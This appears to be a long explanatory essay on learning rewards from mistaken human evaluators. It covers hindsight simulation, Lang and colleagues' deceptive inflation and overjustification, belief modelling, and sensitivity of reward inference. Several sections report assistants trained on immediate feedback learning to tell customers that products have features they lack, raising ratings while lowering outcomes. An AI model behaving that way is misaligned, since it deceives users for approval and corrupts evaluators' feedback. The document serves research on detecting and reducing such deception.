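A chatbot's reply can change what the user expects to happen next. Marklund and Van Roy's theorem separates an evaluator's reward from her mistaken forecast only if she applies the same forecast to everything she compares. If each reply shifts her forecast, a learner can earn a higher score by making her more optimistic, even if her outcomes don't improve.

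Suppose roadworks will jam the bridge tomorrow with probability 0.8, and the driver asks an assistant which road to take. She cares only about time and believes what the assistant tells her. If the assistant answers accurately, she takes the long road and expects a 35-minute trip. If it says the bridge will be clear, she expects a 20-minute trip over the bridge. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, she prefers the false reply 82 per cent of the time if she has to choose straight away. But the bridge will take 52 minutes on average, and if she knew that when she chose, she would prefer the accurate reply 85 per cent of the time.

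### Foresight and hindsight

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, describe these two ways of judging advice with a pair of formulas. Let $s$ be the state of the world when the conversation ends and $z$ the user's state of mind. Let $EU(s,z)$ be the total discounted reward she can expect from then on, given what someone in that state of mind would do. Her *foresight value* is

$$V_{\text{foresight}}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[EU(s,z)\big]$$

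where $b$ is her own belief about the world. The *hindsight value* replaces her belief with that of a world model, $P_W$:

$$V_{\text{hindsight}}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P_W}\big[EU(s,z)\big]$$

Both formulas include her state of mind because it determines what she does next. After the false reply, she takes the bridge under both formulas. In the first, her state of mind also determines which world she imagines, so the trip scores −20. In the second, the jam probability of 0.8 comes from the world model, so the trip scores −52.

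The learner can't raise the hindsight value by making the evaluator more optimistic, as long as the world model's input excludes the conversation. This holds even if the world model is inaccurate, but an inaccurate model can still reward bad advice. If it put the chance of a jam below 0.375, it would rate the bridge above the long road, and the false reply would again score best.

Liang and colleagues turn this into a training method called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. After each conversation, a language model simulates what the user does and what happens as a result. The evaluator sees this simulated outcome before judging the conversation.

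### Advice about televisions, restaurants and courses

They tested the method on assistants that advise people on shopping, restaurants and online courses. The customer chooses among three options and has one absolute requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The assistant can read a table of eight features for each option, though some entries may be unspecified. The customer can't see the table and has to ask the assistant.

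A customer who buys nothing gets a utility of 0, and one who buys something without the required feature gets −1. Otherwise, the utility is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. If the cheapest 8K television costs $1,438 and the customer buys one for $1,860, the utility is 0.77.

The assistants were two small language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. For each task, the researchers collected 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, made the comparisons in place of people. It played the customer, decided what to buy and chose the better of two conversations. With immediate feedback, it compared the conversations as soon as they ended. With what the researchers call partial hindsight, it was first told whether its purchase met the requirement.

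With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while utility fell. The table shows the final results for Llama-2-7B on the shopping task, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

| Training | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Outcomes simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Outcomes simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

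Customers of the first assistant would have done better to buy nothing. Restaurant and course advice showed the same pattern. The last row supports the claim that the world model needn't be very accurate. The small model simulated outcomes less well, but using it still removed most of the harm. However, outcomes in these tasks follow from a table of features, so they are much easier to predict than the effects of medical or financial advice.

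The training algorithm also mattered. The table's results come from an algorithm that keeps generating new replies and scoring them with a learned reward. When the researchers instead trained the assistant directly on the recorded comparisons, immediate feedback lowered utility to −0.51. An assistant that keeps trying new replies probably has more chances to find ones that please the evaluator for the wrong reasons.

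### Do real customers react in the same way?

Liang and colleagues then asked 200 people to shop with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B. The participants rated the assistant from 1 to 5, found out whether their purchase met the requirement, rated the assistant again and decided whether to keep the item.

| | Immediate feedback | Partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
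| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost the same, so nobody could have told from them that one assistant was much worse. This is good evidence that training with simulated customers can produce an assistant that misleads real ones. The study used only ten shopping scenarios and replies written in advance. In a separate check, also on ten scenarios, the simulated judge always preferred the same shop as the majority of 30 people. These results don't show what would have happened if people had made the training comparisons.

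The researchers also gave the shopping assistants three general tests, without further training. TruthfulQA contains questions that models often answer with common falsehoods, HaluEval tests whether a model can spot made-up content, and TrustLLM covers made-up content, flattery and privacy. On all three, the version trained with hindsight did better than the one trained on immediate feedback. On HaluEval's question-answering part, the original Llama-3-8B scored 57 per cent, compared with 50 after training on immediate feedback and 58 after training with hindsight. On TrustLLM's tests for made-up content, the average was 44 per cent for the original model, 43 after immediate feedback and 50 after hindsight. Some of these differences are small, but it is surprising that training on shopping advice affected answers to unrelated questions.

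A later paper by the same group, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), looks more closely at the models trained on immediate feedback. The researchers controlled what the assistant knew about the cheapest product and recorded how often it said the product had the feature the customer wanted.

| What the assistant knew | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
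| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

*Machine Bullshit* estimates the assistant's beliefs from the probabilities the assistant gave to multiple-choice answers. These beliefs had changed much less than the assistant's claims, so the assistant hadn't simply become confused. Misleading statements that were literally true also did more damage after training, when each was associated with a fall of 0.89 in the customer's utility, compared with 0.49 before. The paper reuses the earlier models, so it improves the explanation of the first result but doesn't independently replicate it.

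### What simulated outcomes leave out

Hindsight can correct only the errors that the outcome reveals. In one failure that Liang and colleagues report, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The assistant mentioned a suitable model at $950 and left out another at $770. The customer bought the first. Partial hindsight would have confirmed that it had adjustable racks, but would not have revealed the cheaper model. Liang and colleagues also tested a version in which the evaluator sees full information about every option. This brought satisfaction and utility closer together, but outside a simulation, people rarely find out what would have happened had they chosen differently.

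Some consequences also arrive too late for the simulation to include them. If the evaluator sees $N$ steps of the future, the consequences that remain hidden can change the difference between two returns by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}\,(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, this limit is 9 with no hindsight and about 0.05 after 50 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, it is still about 60 after 50 steps. The formula also assumes that the steps the evaluator sees are correct, so it doesn't cover mistakes in the simulation.

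Rare disasters cause a different problem if the evaluator sees one simulated outcome per comparison. Suppose the bridge takes 20 minutes on 99 mornings in 100, but on the other morning there is an accident as bad for the driver as 3,000 minutes of driving. On average, the bridge is then as bad as about 50 minutes of driving, so the driver should take the 35-minute road. But the evaluator sees a quick crossing in 99 comparisons out of 100, and overall she prefers the advice to take the bridge about 81 per cent of the time. A learner that fits a single score to each piece of advice will give the bridge advice the higher score. Showing the evaluator many outcomes at once, or their average, would avoid this.

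The simulation also has to predict what the user will do with the advice. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) points out that a description of a user may look reasonable but lack information needed to reproduce the user's behaviour. If the simulated driver follows every recommendation and the real one ignores half of them, the evaluator will judge trips the real driver would not take.

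### Judging work that one can't fully see

Evaluators can also be wrong about what has already happened. In *RLHS*, the evaluator has to predict the future. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) instead studies an evaluator who sees only part of what the learner did and has to guess the rest.

Let $G(\tau)$ be the true return of a trajectory $\tau$, and let $O(\tau)$ be what the evaluator sees of it. She responds with a belief $B(\tau' \mid O(\tau))$, which gives a probability to each trajectory $\tau'$ that might have taken place. The return as it appears to her is

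$$G_{\text{obs}}(\tau) = \sum_{\tau'} B(\tau' \mid O(\tau))\, G(\tau')$$

If the evaluator makes comparisons by the Boltzmann rule and the learner assumes she saw everything, it will infer $G_{\text{obs}}$, up to a constant, instead of $G$. Training then maximises $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$, the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$ under the policy, when it should maximise $J(\pi)$, the average of $G$.

Lang and colleagues split her mistake about a trajectory into an *overestimation error* and an *underestimation error*:

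$$E^+(\tau) = \max\big(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(\tau) - G(\tau)\big), \qquad E^-(\tau) = \max\big(0,\; G(\tau) - G_{\text{obs}}(\tau)\big)$$

Writing $\bar E^+$ and $\bar E^-$ for their averages under a policy, we get

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + \bar E^+(\pi) - \bar E^-(\pi)$$

A policy can therefore look better by doing better work, by causing more overestimation or by causing less underestimation.

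Suppose the learner does repairs. A sound repair is worth 10 and an unsound one is worth 0. The evaluator can see only whether a repair looks neat. She believes that 90 per cent of neat repairs and 50 per cent of untidy ones are sound, so she scores them 9 and 5. The learner can follow one of three policies:

- *Careful*: every repair is sound, and half of them look neat.
- *Neat*: every repair looks neat, and 60 per cent are sound.
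- *Certified*: every repair is sound and comes with proof, which costs 2 to produce. The evaluator understands the proof and its cost.

| Policy | True return | Apparent return | Overestimation | Underestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| Neat | 6 | 9 | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| Certified | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Training picks the neat policy, which is the worst of the three. If the evaluator were more sceptical and thought only 70 per cent of neat repairs were sound, the neat policy would look worth 7 and the careful one 6. Training would then pick the certified policy, which wastes 2 on every repair to convince her. With these policies, however much she trusts neat repairs, the careful policy won't look best to her unless she also thinks better of untidy ones.

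Lang and colleagues prove that a failure of this kind always takes one of these forms, or both. Let $\pi^*$ be a policy that is truly best but doesn't look best, and let $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ be one that looks best but isn't. Assume also that the same trajectory always looks the same to the evaluator. Compared with $\pi^*$, the policy $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ must then show at least one of the following:

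- *Deceptive inflation*: it causes more overestimation on average, and its apparent return is higher.
- *Overjustification*: it causes less underestimation on average, and its true return is lower.

The proof follows from the equation for $J_{\text{obs}}$. Compared with $\pi^*$, the policy $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ has a lower true return but a higher apparent one, so its $\bar E^+ - \bar E^-$ must be larger. That requires a larger $\bar E^+$, a smaller $\bar E^-$ or both. The neat policy shows both, since overestimation rises from 0 to 3.6 and underestimation falls from 3 to 0.6. The certified policy shows only overjustification.

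Giving the evaluator better information can be a fault when it takes time from something more useful. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting detailing last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps. The supervisor is better informed, but the hour would have been more useful if the student had spent only 15 minutes on past work.

The word "deceptive" in the theorem doesn't imply intent on the learner's part. Training selects whatever scores well, and the evaluator's false beliefs can raise the score. The gap would disappear if the evaluator knew which policy the learner was following, understood the environment and reasoned perfectly. She would then know that only 60 per cent of the neat policy's repairs are sound, and would score every repair by that policy 6. In practice, she trusts neat work because of past experience, and that trust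 may no longer be justified once training starts to select for neatness.

### Working backwards from a known belief

If the learner knows what the evaluator believes when she sees a repair, it can correct for her limited view. She believes a neat repair is 40 percentage points more likely to be sound than an untidy one, and she scores it 4 points higher. The learner can therefore infer that a sound repair is worth 4/0.4 = 10 points more than an unsound one, which is correct. With this reward, the learner chooses the careful policy, although the evaluator still thinks the neat policy is better.

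This is the same division as in the example of the dog on two paths, and it can fail in the same way. Suppose she thinks 70 per cent of repairs are sound, whatever they look like. She then scores every repair 7, which fits a worth of 10 for sound repairs and 0 for unsound ones, but also a worth of 4 for sound repairs and 14 for unsound ones. The learner could not tell which is right, however much feedback it received about neat and untidy repairs.

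Lang and colleagues describe exactly what remains unknown. A return function $\tilde G$ fits all of the evaluator's comparisons if and only if

$$\tilde G = G + D + c$$

where $c$ is a constant and $D$ is a return function whose average under her belief is zero after every possible observation. They call the set of all such $D$ the *ambiguity*. If the only such $D$ is zero everywhere, the ambiguity vanishes, and the comparisons determine the true return up to a constant. Otherwise, some return functions that fit her feedback can lead to a very bad policy. Lang and colleagues give an example in which some are even worse to follow than $G_{\text{obs}}$, so correcting for her beliefs can do more harm than ignoring them.

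They tried the correction in four small simulations. Standard training never found the best policy, while training that took the evaluator's beliefs into account found it in three. In one of those three, the ambiguity remained, and the researchers attributed the success to luck. They also gave the learner the simulated evaluator's exact beliefs, which nobody could do for a real person.

They prove that if the ambiguity vanishes, a sufficiently small error in the assumed belief causes only a small error in the inferred return. But the error in the belief may have to be very small. Suppose the evaluator thinks that 72 per cent of neat repairs and 70 per cent of untidy ones are sound, so she scores them 7.2 and 7.0. If the learner swaps the two percentages, it concludes that an unsound repair is worth 10 more than a sound one.

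Evaluations in which the evaluator sees everything would reduce the reliance on beliefs. Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few of these, which take more resources, with many that take fewer.

### Beliefs about a few features

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) assume that a person judges behaviour by a limited number of features and adds up how much she likes each one, since people don't assign probabilities to every possible history of the world. The learner needs to know which features she thinks are present in what she sees, and which are really present in any behaviour it might choose.

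In their simplest example, a child called Alice scores four stories:

| What Alice notices in the story | Her score |
|---|---|
| Rule-breaking 1, moral lessons 1 | −3 |
| Non-linear storytelling 1, moral lessons 1 | 1 |
| Scariness 1, moral lessons 1 | 0 |
| Non-linear storytelling 3, moral lessons 2 | 4 |

From the second and fourth stories, the learner can infer that she values non-linear storytelling at 2 and moral lessons at −1. The other two stories then show that she values rule-breaking at −2 and scariness at 1. These four answers are enough to predict her score for any story, as long as no other features matter and the values add up in this way.

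The method can work even if the evaluator misses things. In another example, someone scoring computer code overlooks a security flaw. If she never notices it in any of the code she sees, her scores contain no information about how much she minds it, and a reward that favours flaws fits as well as one that penalises them. If the researchers add one piece of code in which she does notice the flaw, the learner can infer that she dislikes it. She can still miss it elsewhere, as long as the learner knows when she does. More generally, the ambiguity disappears if the combinations of features she perceives are varied enough to reconstruct every combination that can actually occur.

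Researchers have begun to measure this kind of belief in conversations. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, list the facts that matter in a conversation, such as the features of a house for sale. After each message, they compare what a simulated listener believes about each fact with the truth. This measure matched people's judgements of deception better than the other measures they tried, and training a model with it as a penalty reduced deceptive dialogue by 77.6 per cent compared with other instruction-tuned models. The method penalises false beliefs directly, so it doesn't have to infer what the listener wants, but it needs a list of the relevant facts and their true values. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, object that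 beliefs specified by hand like this don't carry over to open-ended tasks in free-form language.

### A model that only has to cover the belief

Lang and Forré therefore ask whether the learner needs to know exactly which features a person considers. In their terms, one belief model *covers* another if it can reproduce every combination of true return and feedback that the other allows. For example, an evaluator may think only about whether a repair is sound, while the learner's model contains twenty measurements of strength and wear. The learner's model covers hers if a single weighted sum of those measurements always equals soundness, both for what happened and for what she believes happened.

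If the covering model has no ambiguity, the learner can use it to infer the correct return without finding out which features the evaluator has in mind. But a model that covers more possibilities has at least as much ambiguity as hers, and often more. In one example, a robot hand has to press a button on a two-by-two grid, and the evaluator sees the grid only from below. She doesn't care how the scene is oriented. A model that allows a different reward for each orientation covers hers but leaves the return ambiguous. The ambiguity disappears if the learner also knows that mirror images and rotations of the scene must have the same reward.

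For realistic tasks, Lang and Forré propose building the covering model from large language models, whose internal representations may contain human concepts as weighted sums. One model would read everything the learner did, while a second would read only what the evaluator saw and represent it as she understands it. Researchers would fit a reward on the second model's representations to reproduce her feedback, then apply the same reward to the first model's representations.

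Lang and Forré have not tested this proposal, and they don't yet have a theory of what happens if the covering is only approximate. The part they consider most speculative is getting the second model to overlook the same things as the evaluator. They suggest instructing it to think like a typical evaluator, or using a version from earlier in its training, when it was less capable. But a model may imitate a person's answers while still representing facts the person would have missed. If the second model notices a flaw that the evaluator overlooked in a repair, the learner will treat her approval of the repair as evidence that she doesn't mind the flaw.

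## How large is the error in the learned policy, and does more data remove it?

Every behavioural model of a person is approximate, so we need to know how much harm a small error in the model can do and whether collecting more data can make up for it.

### Too few mornings or the wrong model

The usual measure of harm is *regret*, the true reward that a person loses because the learner follows the policy it has learned instead of the best one:

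$$\text{Regret} = J^{\pi^*}(r^*) - J^{\hat\pi}(r^*)$$

Here $r^*$ is the true reward, $\pi^*$ is the best policy under it, and $\hat\pi$ is the policy the learner chose using the reward it inferred. Both terms use the true reward, so an error in the inferred reward causes regret only if it changes the policy for the worse. The bridge takes 24 minutes on average, so if the learner sends the driver who cares only about time along the 35-minute road, the regret is 11 minutes a day.

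Even if the learner is told that she expects 52 minutes on the bridge, a small sample can still lead to an error. If she takes the long road on at least 19 of the first 20 mornings, which happens about one time in six, the learner infers that she likes that road enough to stay on it. After 100 mornings, the chance of such an error is below 1 per cent.

If the learner wrongly assumes that she knows the traffic, its estimate of her liking for the long road is typically within 3 minutes of 28 after 100 mornings and within 0.3 minutes after 10,000, although the true figure is zero. More data removes the random part of the error but leaves the bias, so the learner becomes more certain of the wrong answer and the regret stays at 11 minutes a day.

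### A tiny error in the model and a huge error in the reward

The driver's forecast is badly wrong, but we might hope that a small error in the behavioural model would do little harm. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied when this is true. Their learner chooses the reward parameters $\theta$ that make the demonstrations most probable. They measure the error in the model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's action probabilities and the predicted ones, and the error in the reward by the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters.

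Their first result is that even a very small error in the behavioural model can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. For any task with continuous actions, any behavioural model, any set of demonstrations and any tolerance, there is a possible person whose behaviour stays within that tolerance of the model's predictions in every state and for every reward, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible.

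The proof changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions that appear in the data. In the paper's example, someone chooses a number between 0 and 1, and prefers low numbers if $\theta$ is near 0 and high ones if it is near 1. She behaves exactly as the model predicts unless $\theta$ is below 0.001, in which case she is a billion times as likely as predicted to choose a number in one very narrow window. If the window is at 0.9 and is $10^{-15}$ wide, she still chooses a number in it less than once in a million tries, so the model's predictions are almost perfect. But if the only recorded choice falls in the window, the learner infers that $\theta$ is close to 1.

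Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the person's bias has to fall on exactly the recorded actions. The data would also be very improbable, because she almost never chooses a number in the window, even though each one is more likely than any single number outside it.

### When the error stays in proportion

Their second result rules out such spikes by assuming that action probabilities respond smoothly to the reward. More exactly, the logarithm of each action's probability must be a strongly concave function of $\theta$, which means that it curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount $c > 0$. Hong and colleagues explain the idea with ice cream. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, increasing the reward of chocolate should never make her switch to vanilla. Many natural biases satisfy this, although the paper includes a simple navigation task that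 doesn't. If the demonstrations also determine the reward uniquely, then on average over possible datasets

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{person}}(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{model}}(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big]$$

The right-hand side averages the model's error over the states the person visits, using only her true reward. Halving the model's error halves the upper limit on the squared error in the reward.

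A proportional limit can still be too loose to help. If we suppose that the driver's liking for either road is worth at most 30 minutes, her choices satisfy the assumption with $c$ about 0.00009. The model predicts that she will take the long road on 25 per cent of mornings, but she takes it on 85 per cent, which is a divergence of 0.80. The theorem then limits the error in the inferred liking to 134 minutes, but the 30-minute supposition already limits it to 60.

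Hong and colleagues also derive limits for two common biases. If $\Delta$ is the largest total difference between the transition probabilities the person believes and those the learner assumes, the model's error is at most

$$\frac{2\,|\mathcal{A}|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ the largest reward. With two actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, this is $400\Delta$, so a $\Delta$ of only 0.01 gives a limit of 4. A divergence of 4 is enormous. It would allow the person to always take an action that the model expects 2 per cent of the time. If the person's discount factor is 0.89 and the learner assumes 0.9, the corresponding limit is about 3.6.

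### Grid worlds, Lunar Lander and ten people

The theory permits both outcomes, so Hong and colleagues tested which one occurs with realistic biases. In three small grid worlds, a simulated person could walk to a distant goal past squares of lava or settle for a nearer square with a reward of 1. The learner inferred the reward at the goal from the person's behaviour. Moves went astray 30 per cent of the time. In one set of tests the person underestimated this risk, and in another she discounted the future too heavily. As the researchers increased either bias, the error in the inferred reward grew steadily, without sudden jumps.

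They found the same in Lunar Lander, where the learner had to infer the position of the landing pad. Some simulated pilots misjudged the engines' power, and others had not finished learning to fly.

In the test with real people, ten participants played a version of the game with simpler controls. Many did not allow properly for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a single policy to imitate all ten, then gave the learner a series of behavioural models that mixed this policy with a near-optimal one. The more closely the model matched the human policy, the smaller the error in the inferred position.

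These experiments support the more optimistic view for ordinary biases. But in each of them the learner had only one number to infer, so it had little room to make a wrong model fit the behavior by inferring a strange reward. The better models of real players also came from mixing in the correct answer, whereas a researcher improving a model in practice may correct one mistake and leave another that it was cancelling out. The theorem allows this, because a better model lowers the upper limit on the error but not necessarily the error itself.

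### From the reward to the policy

Hong and colleagues give no upper bound on regret. A learner may use the reward in an unforeseen environment, and in some environments a tiny disagreement about rewards causes a large loss, as in the fishing example.

Regret needn't be proportional to the error in the reward. In the driving example, the driver believes the chance of a jam is $p$, but the learner assumes she knows the true chance, 0.1. The learner therefore infers a liking for the long road worth $40(p - 0.1)$ minutes. This error grows linearly with $p$, but the regret stays at zero until $p$ reaches 0.375, where the inferred liking is 11 minutes. Above that point, the learner changes roads and the regret jumps to 11 minutes a day.

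Villin and colleagues get a smoother result because their learner, like the expert, follows a soft policy, which doesn't always take the best action, and they count randomness as slightly valuable in itself. A small error in the reward then shifts the action probabilities only a little. Near the best policy, such a shift reduces performance very little, and the loss grows with the square of the error. Suppose the learner follows such a policy for a driver who cares only about time. If it wrongly infers that the driver likes the long road enough to spend 2 extra minutes on it, the regret is about 2 seconds a day. If the error is 4 minutes, the regret is about 10 seconds a day.

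They apply this to an expert whose behaviour doesn't quite match the learner's model. They assume that some reward close to her true one would explain everything she does in every environment where the learner can watch her. The learner gradually finds that nearby reward. Part of the learner's regret shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/N$ after $N$ demonstrations. The rest is proportional to the expert's own regret and remains no matter how many demonstrations the learner sees, so the learner ends up doing about as well as she does.

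If the only mistake is in $\beta$, the expert's regret is at most

$$C\left(\frac{\beta_{\text{expert}}}{\beta_{\text{assumed}}} - 1\right)^2$$

where $C$ depends on the task. An error of 10 per cent in $\beta$ gives $0.01C$, and an error of 20 per cent gives $0.04C$. This may seem to contradict Skalse and Abate's finding that an error in $\beta$ is harmless. Rescaling the reward doesn't affect a learner that always takes the best action, but it makes a soft policy too random or not random enough.

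The other results can also all be true, because they make different assumptions:

| Result | What it assumes | What a small error in the model can do |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, continuous actions | The person may have any bias, including one designed to mislead | Make the inferred reward almost as wrong as possible |
| Skalse and Abate, wrong discounting or dynamics | The true reward may be anything | Change which policies are best |
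| Hong and colleagues, smooth responses | The data determine the reward | Cause a squared error in the reward that is at most proportional |
| Villin and colleagues | A nearby reward explains all the behaviour | Cause regret that grows with the square of the error |

The reassuring results do not apply to the cases used in the alarming ones. Villin and colleagues also define "nearby" strictly. For a task of $H$ steps, the distance between the two rewards must be at most $1/(\beta B H(H+1))$, where $B$ limits the size of the features. If $\beta$ and $B$ are both 1, the limit is about 0.009 for ten steps and 0.0001 for a hundred. In the fishing example, where each catch takes about a hundred steps, a reward error large enough to ruin the policy would far exceed this limit.

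### When the learner can't do what the expert does

A learner can also fall short because it can't carry out the expert's policy, even if it knows exactly what she wants. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) calls this misspecification too, although the fault is in the learner's abilities rather than its behavioural model. Its examples include a self-driving car that doesn't recognise hand signals at a junction and a humanoid robot whose joints differ from a person's.

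They separate the learner's shortfall into three parts: too few demonstrations, an imperfect search for a good policy, and the lack of any available policy that matches the expert. For a learner that knows the dynamics and has a finite set $\Pi$ of possible policies, they prove that with high probability the shortfall is at most

$$\frac{3}{1-\gamma}\,\min_{\pi \in \Pi}\|d^{\pi} - d^{E}\|_1 \;+\; \tilde O\!\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\Pi|}{N}}\right)$$

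Here $d^\pi$ and $d^E$ describe how often the learner's policy and the expert visit each state and take each action, and $N$ is the number of recorded state-action pairs. Four times as much data halves the second term. The first term depends only on how closely the learner could ever copy the expert, so more data does not reduce it.

This method compares every pair of policies, which is impossible for a neural network. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues cite an earlier result showing that, without further assumptions, any method may need an amount of practice that grows exponentially with the length of the task. They therefore assume that in the states the expert visits, the learner can always improve its policy nearly as much as if it could take any action. Under this assumption, their algorithm is practical, and the lasting part of the shortfall grows only in proportion to the task's length.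 Behavioural cloning's errors can grow with the square of the length, because each mistake takes the learner further from what the expert demonstrated.

Different data can also help. In one test, the researchers blocked the expert's route through a maze, so a simulated four-legged robot had to find another. The robot failed when it practised from the maze's entrance or from states the expert had visited, but succeeded when it practised from states it could reach itself. However, those states came from recordings of a policy that already solved the blocked maze.

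### Misjudging an expert's skill

Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2020) had earlier measured how much harm a badly wrong model of a person can do, in *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations*. They simulated people who steered a robot across a map with preferred roads, slow zones and areas to avoid. The people differed in their preferences and in how randomly they steered, and the researchers treated more random steering as a lack of skill.

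One learner inferred a person's skill and preferences together, while a second assumed the wrong level of skill, for example that a novice was an expert. After 20 demonstrations, the second learner's regret was about a hundred times the first's. A third learner assumed the wrong preferences and tried to infer only skill. For people with little skill, increasing the number of demonstrations to 40 improved the first learner's estimates but not the third's.

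The skill parameter is essentially $\beta$. An error in it did harm here, despite the finding that such an error is harmless, because Carreno-Medrano and colleagues gave every candidate reward the same overall size. The learner couldn't compensate for the wrong $\beta$ by rescaling the reward, so it changed the balance between preferences instead. The hundredfold difference is an extreme case, because the researchers deliberately chose an assumption far from the truth. Their measure of regret compares the values of states under the true and inferred preferences, which isn't quite the same as the true reward lost.

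Inferring both skill and preferences works less well when the list of possibilities leaves out the person's true skill and preferences. Regret was then about six times as large as when the list included them.

### Different data instead of more

More of the same data can't reveal or correct the learner's mistake about the driver, but data from other conditions can at least reveal it. Suppose roadworks raise the true chance of a jam to 0.5, but the driver still expects 0.8 and keeps the same habit. The learner now infers that her liking for the long road is worth 12 minutes instead of 28. No single value fits both periods, so the learner has evidence that its behavioural model is wrong.

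Villin and colleagues choose the conditions under which a demonstration should reveal the most about what is still unknown. In one test, the learner could choose among 100 random mazes, each with three possible goals. It often chose mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. In an open maze of this kind, the expert wanders at random, which shows that she is indifferent between the ordinary squares.

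In another test, the learner could watch the expert in ten environments that revealed different things about the reward. After 100 demonstrations, its worst regret across 1,000 new environments was 0.126 when it chose which environment to watch, 0.196 when it took them in turn, and 0.244 when it stayed in one. Choosing made no difference when every environment revealed the same information. Some regret also remains in a new environment if its reward depends on something that none of the available environments reveal. The experts were simulated and behaved exactly as the learner assumed, so these tests show how to reduce ambiguity about the reward but not how to correct a wrong model of the expert.

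Similar problems arise when a person can't attend to everything at once. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give the example of someone who teaches a robot to carry a cup of coffee. She concentrates on keeping it upright, so its distance from a laptop varies. They give each feature $i$ its own level of attention $\beta_i$:

$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\Big)$$

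Only the product $\beta_i\theta_i$ affects the demonstrations. If it is zero for the laptop, she may not care about the laptop ($\theta_i = 0$) or may not have been attending to it ($\beta_i = 0$). More demonstrations can't distinguish these cases if her attention stays the same.

Their robot looks for features that vary about as much as they would if nobody were controlling them. It uses a language model to leave out probably irrelevant ones, tells the person which of the rest it is uncertain about, and asks for new demonstrations. In a study with a real robot arm, 12 people first heard that the cup should stay upright, low, and away from people and electronics. They then gave three more demonstrations of each task under each of three conditions. The table shows how these demonstrations changed the quality of the learned behaviour, on a scale where 1 is the difference between the best and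 worst test trajectories.

| Before the new demonstrations | Change |
|---|---|
| The robot gave no guidance | −0.018 |
| The robot showed its current behaviour | −0.016 |
| The robot named the feature it was uncertain about | +0.021 |

Without an explanation, more demonstrations made the result slightly worse. People who watched the robot's behaviour often misidentified which feature was the problem.

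However, the explanation helped mainly because it gave the learner a better behavioural model. After the robot named a feature, the learner assumed that the new demonstrations were mostly about that feature. Without this assumption, the same demonstrations changed the result by −0.017. When Merker and colleagues made the assumption in all three conditions, the conditions no longer differed significantly. The robot also always named the right feature in this study, which it might not do in practice.

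Someone who has already struggled to show what she wants will find it hard to give more demonstrations. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) therefore have the robot ask her to compare two trajectories. The robot keeps what it learned about the features she demonstrated well but discards what it inferred about the neglected ones, since it would otherwise have to use its first questions to correct those mistaken inferences. It also assumes that irrelevant features have almost no weight, then picks the comparison that should reduce its uncertainty most.

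In simulations with few questions, this method did up to 30.8 per cent better than the standard way of choosing comparisons. In a study with people, correcting the starting beliefs and explaining what to focus on each significantly improved the learned reward, and each made the other more effective.

This method still depends on a behavioural model. After asking someone to focus on the laptop, the learner assumes she ignores everything else when she answers. If she picks a trajectory because the cup stays upright, the learner will treat her answer as evidence about the laptop. If the cup tends to stay upright in trajectories that pass close to the laptop, asking more questions will make the learner more confident that she wants the cup near the laptop.
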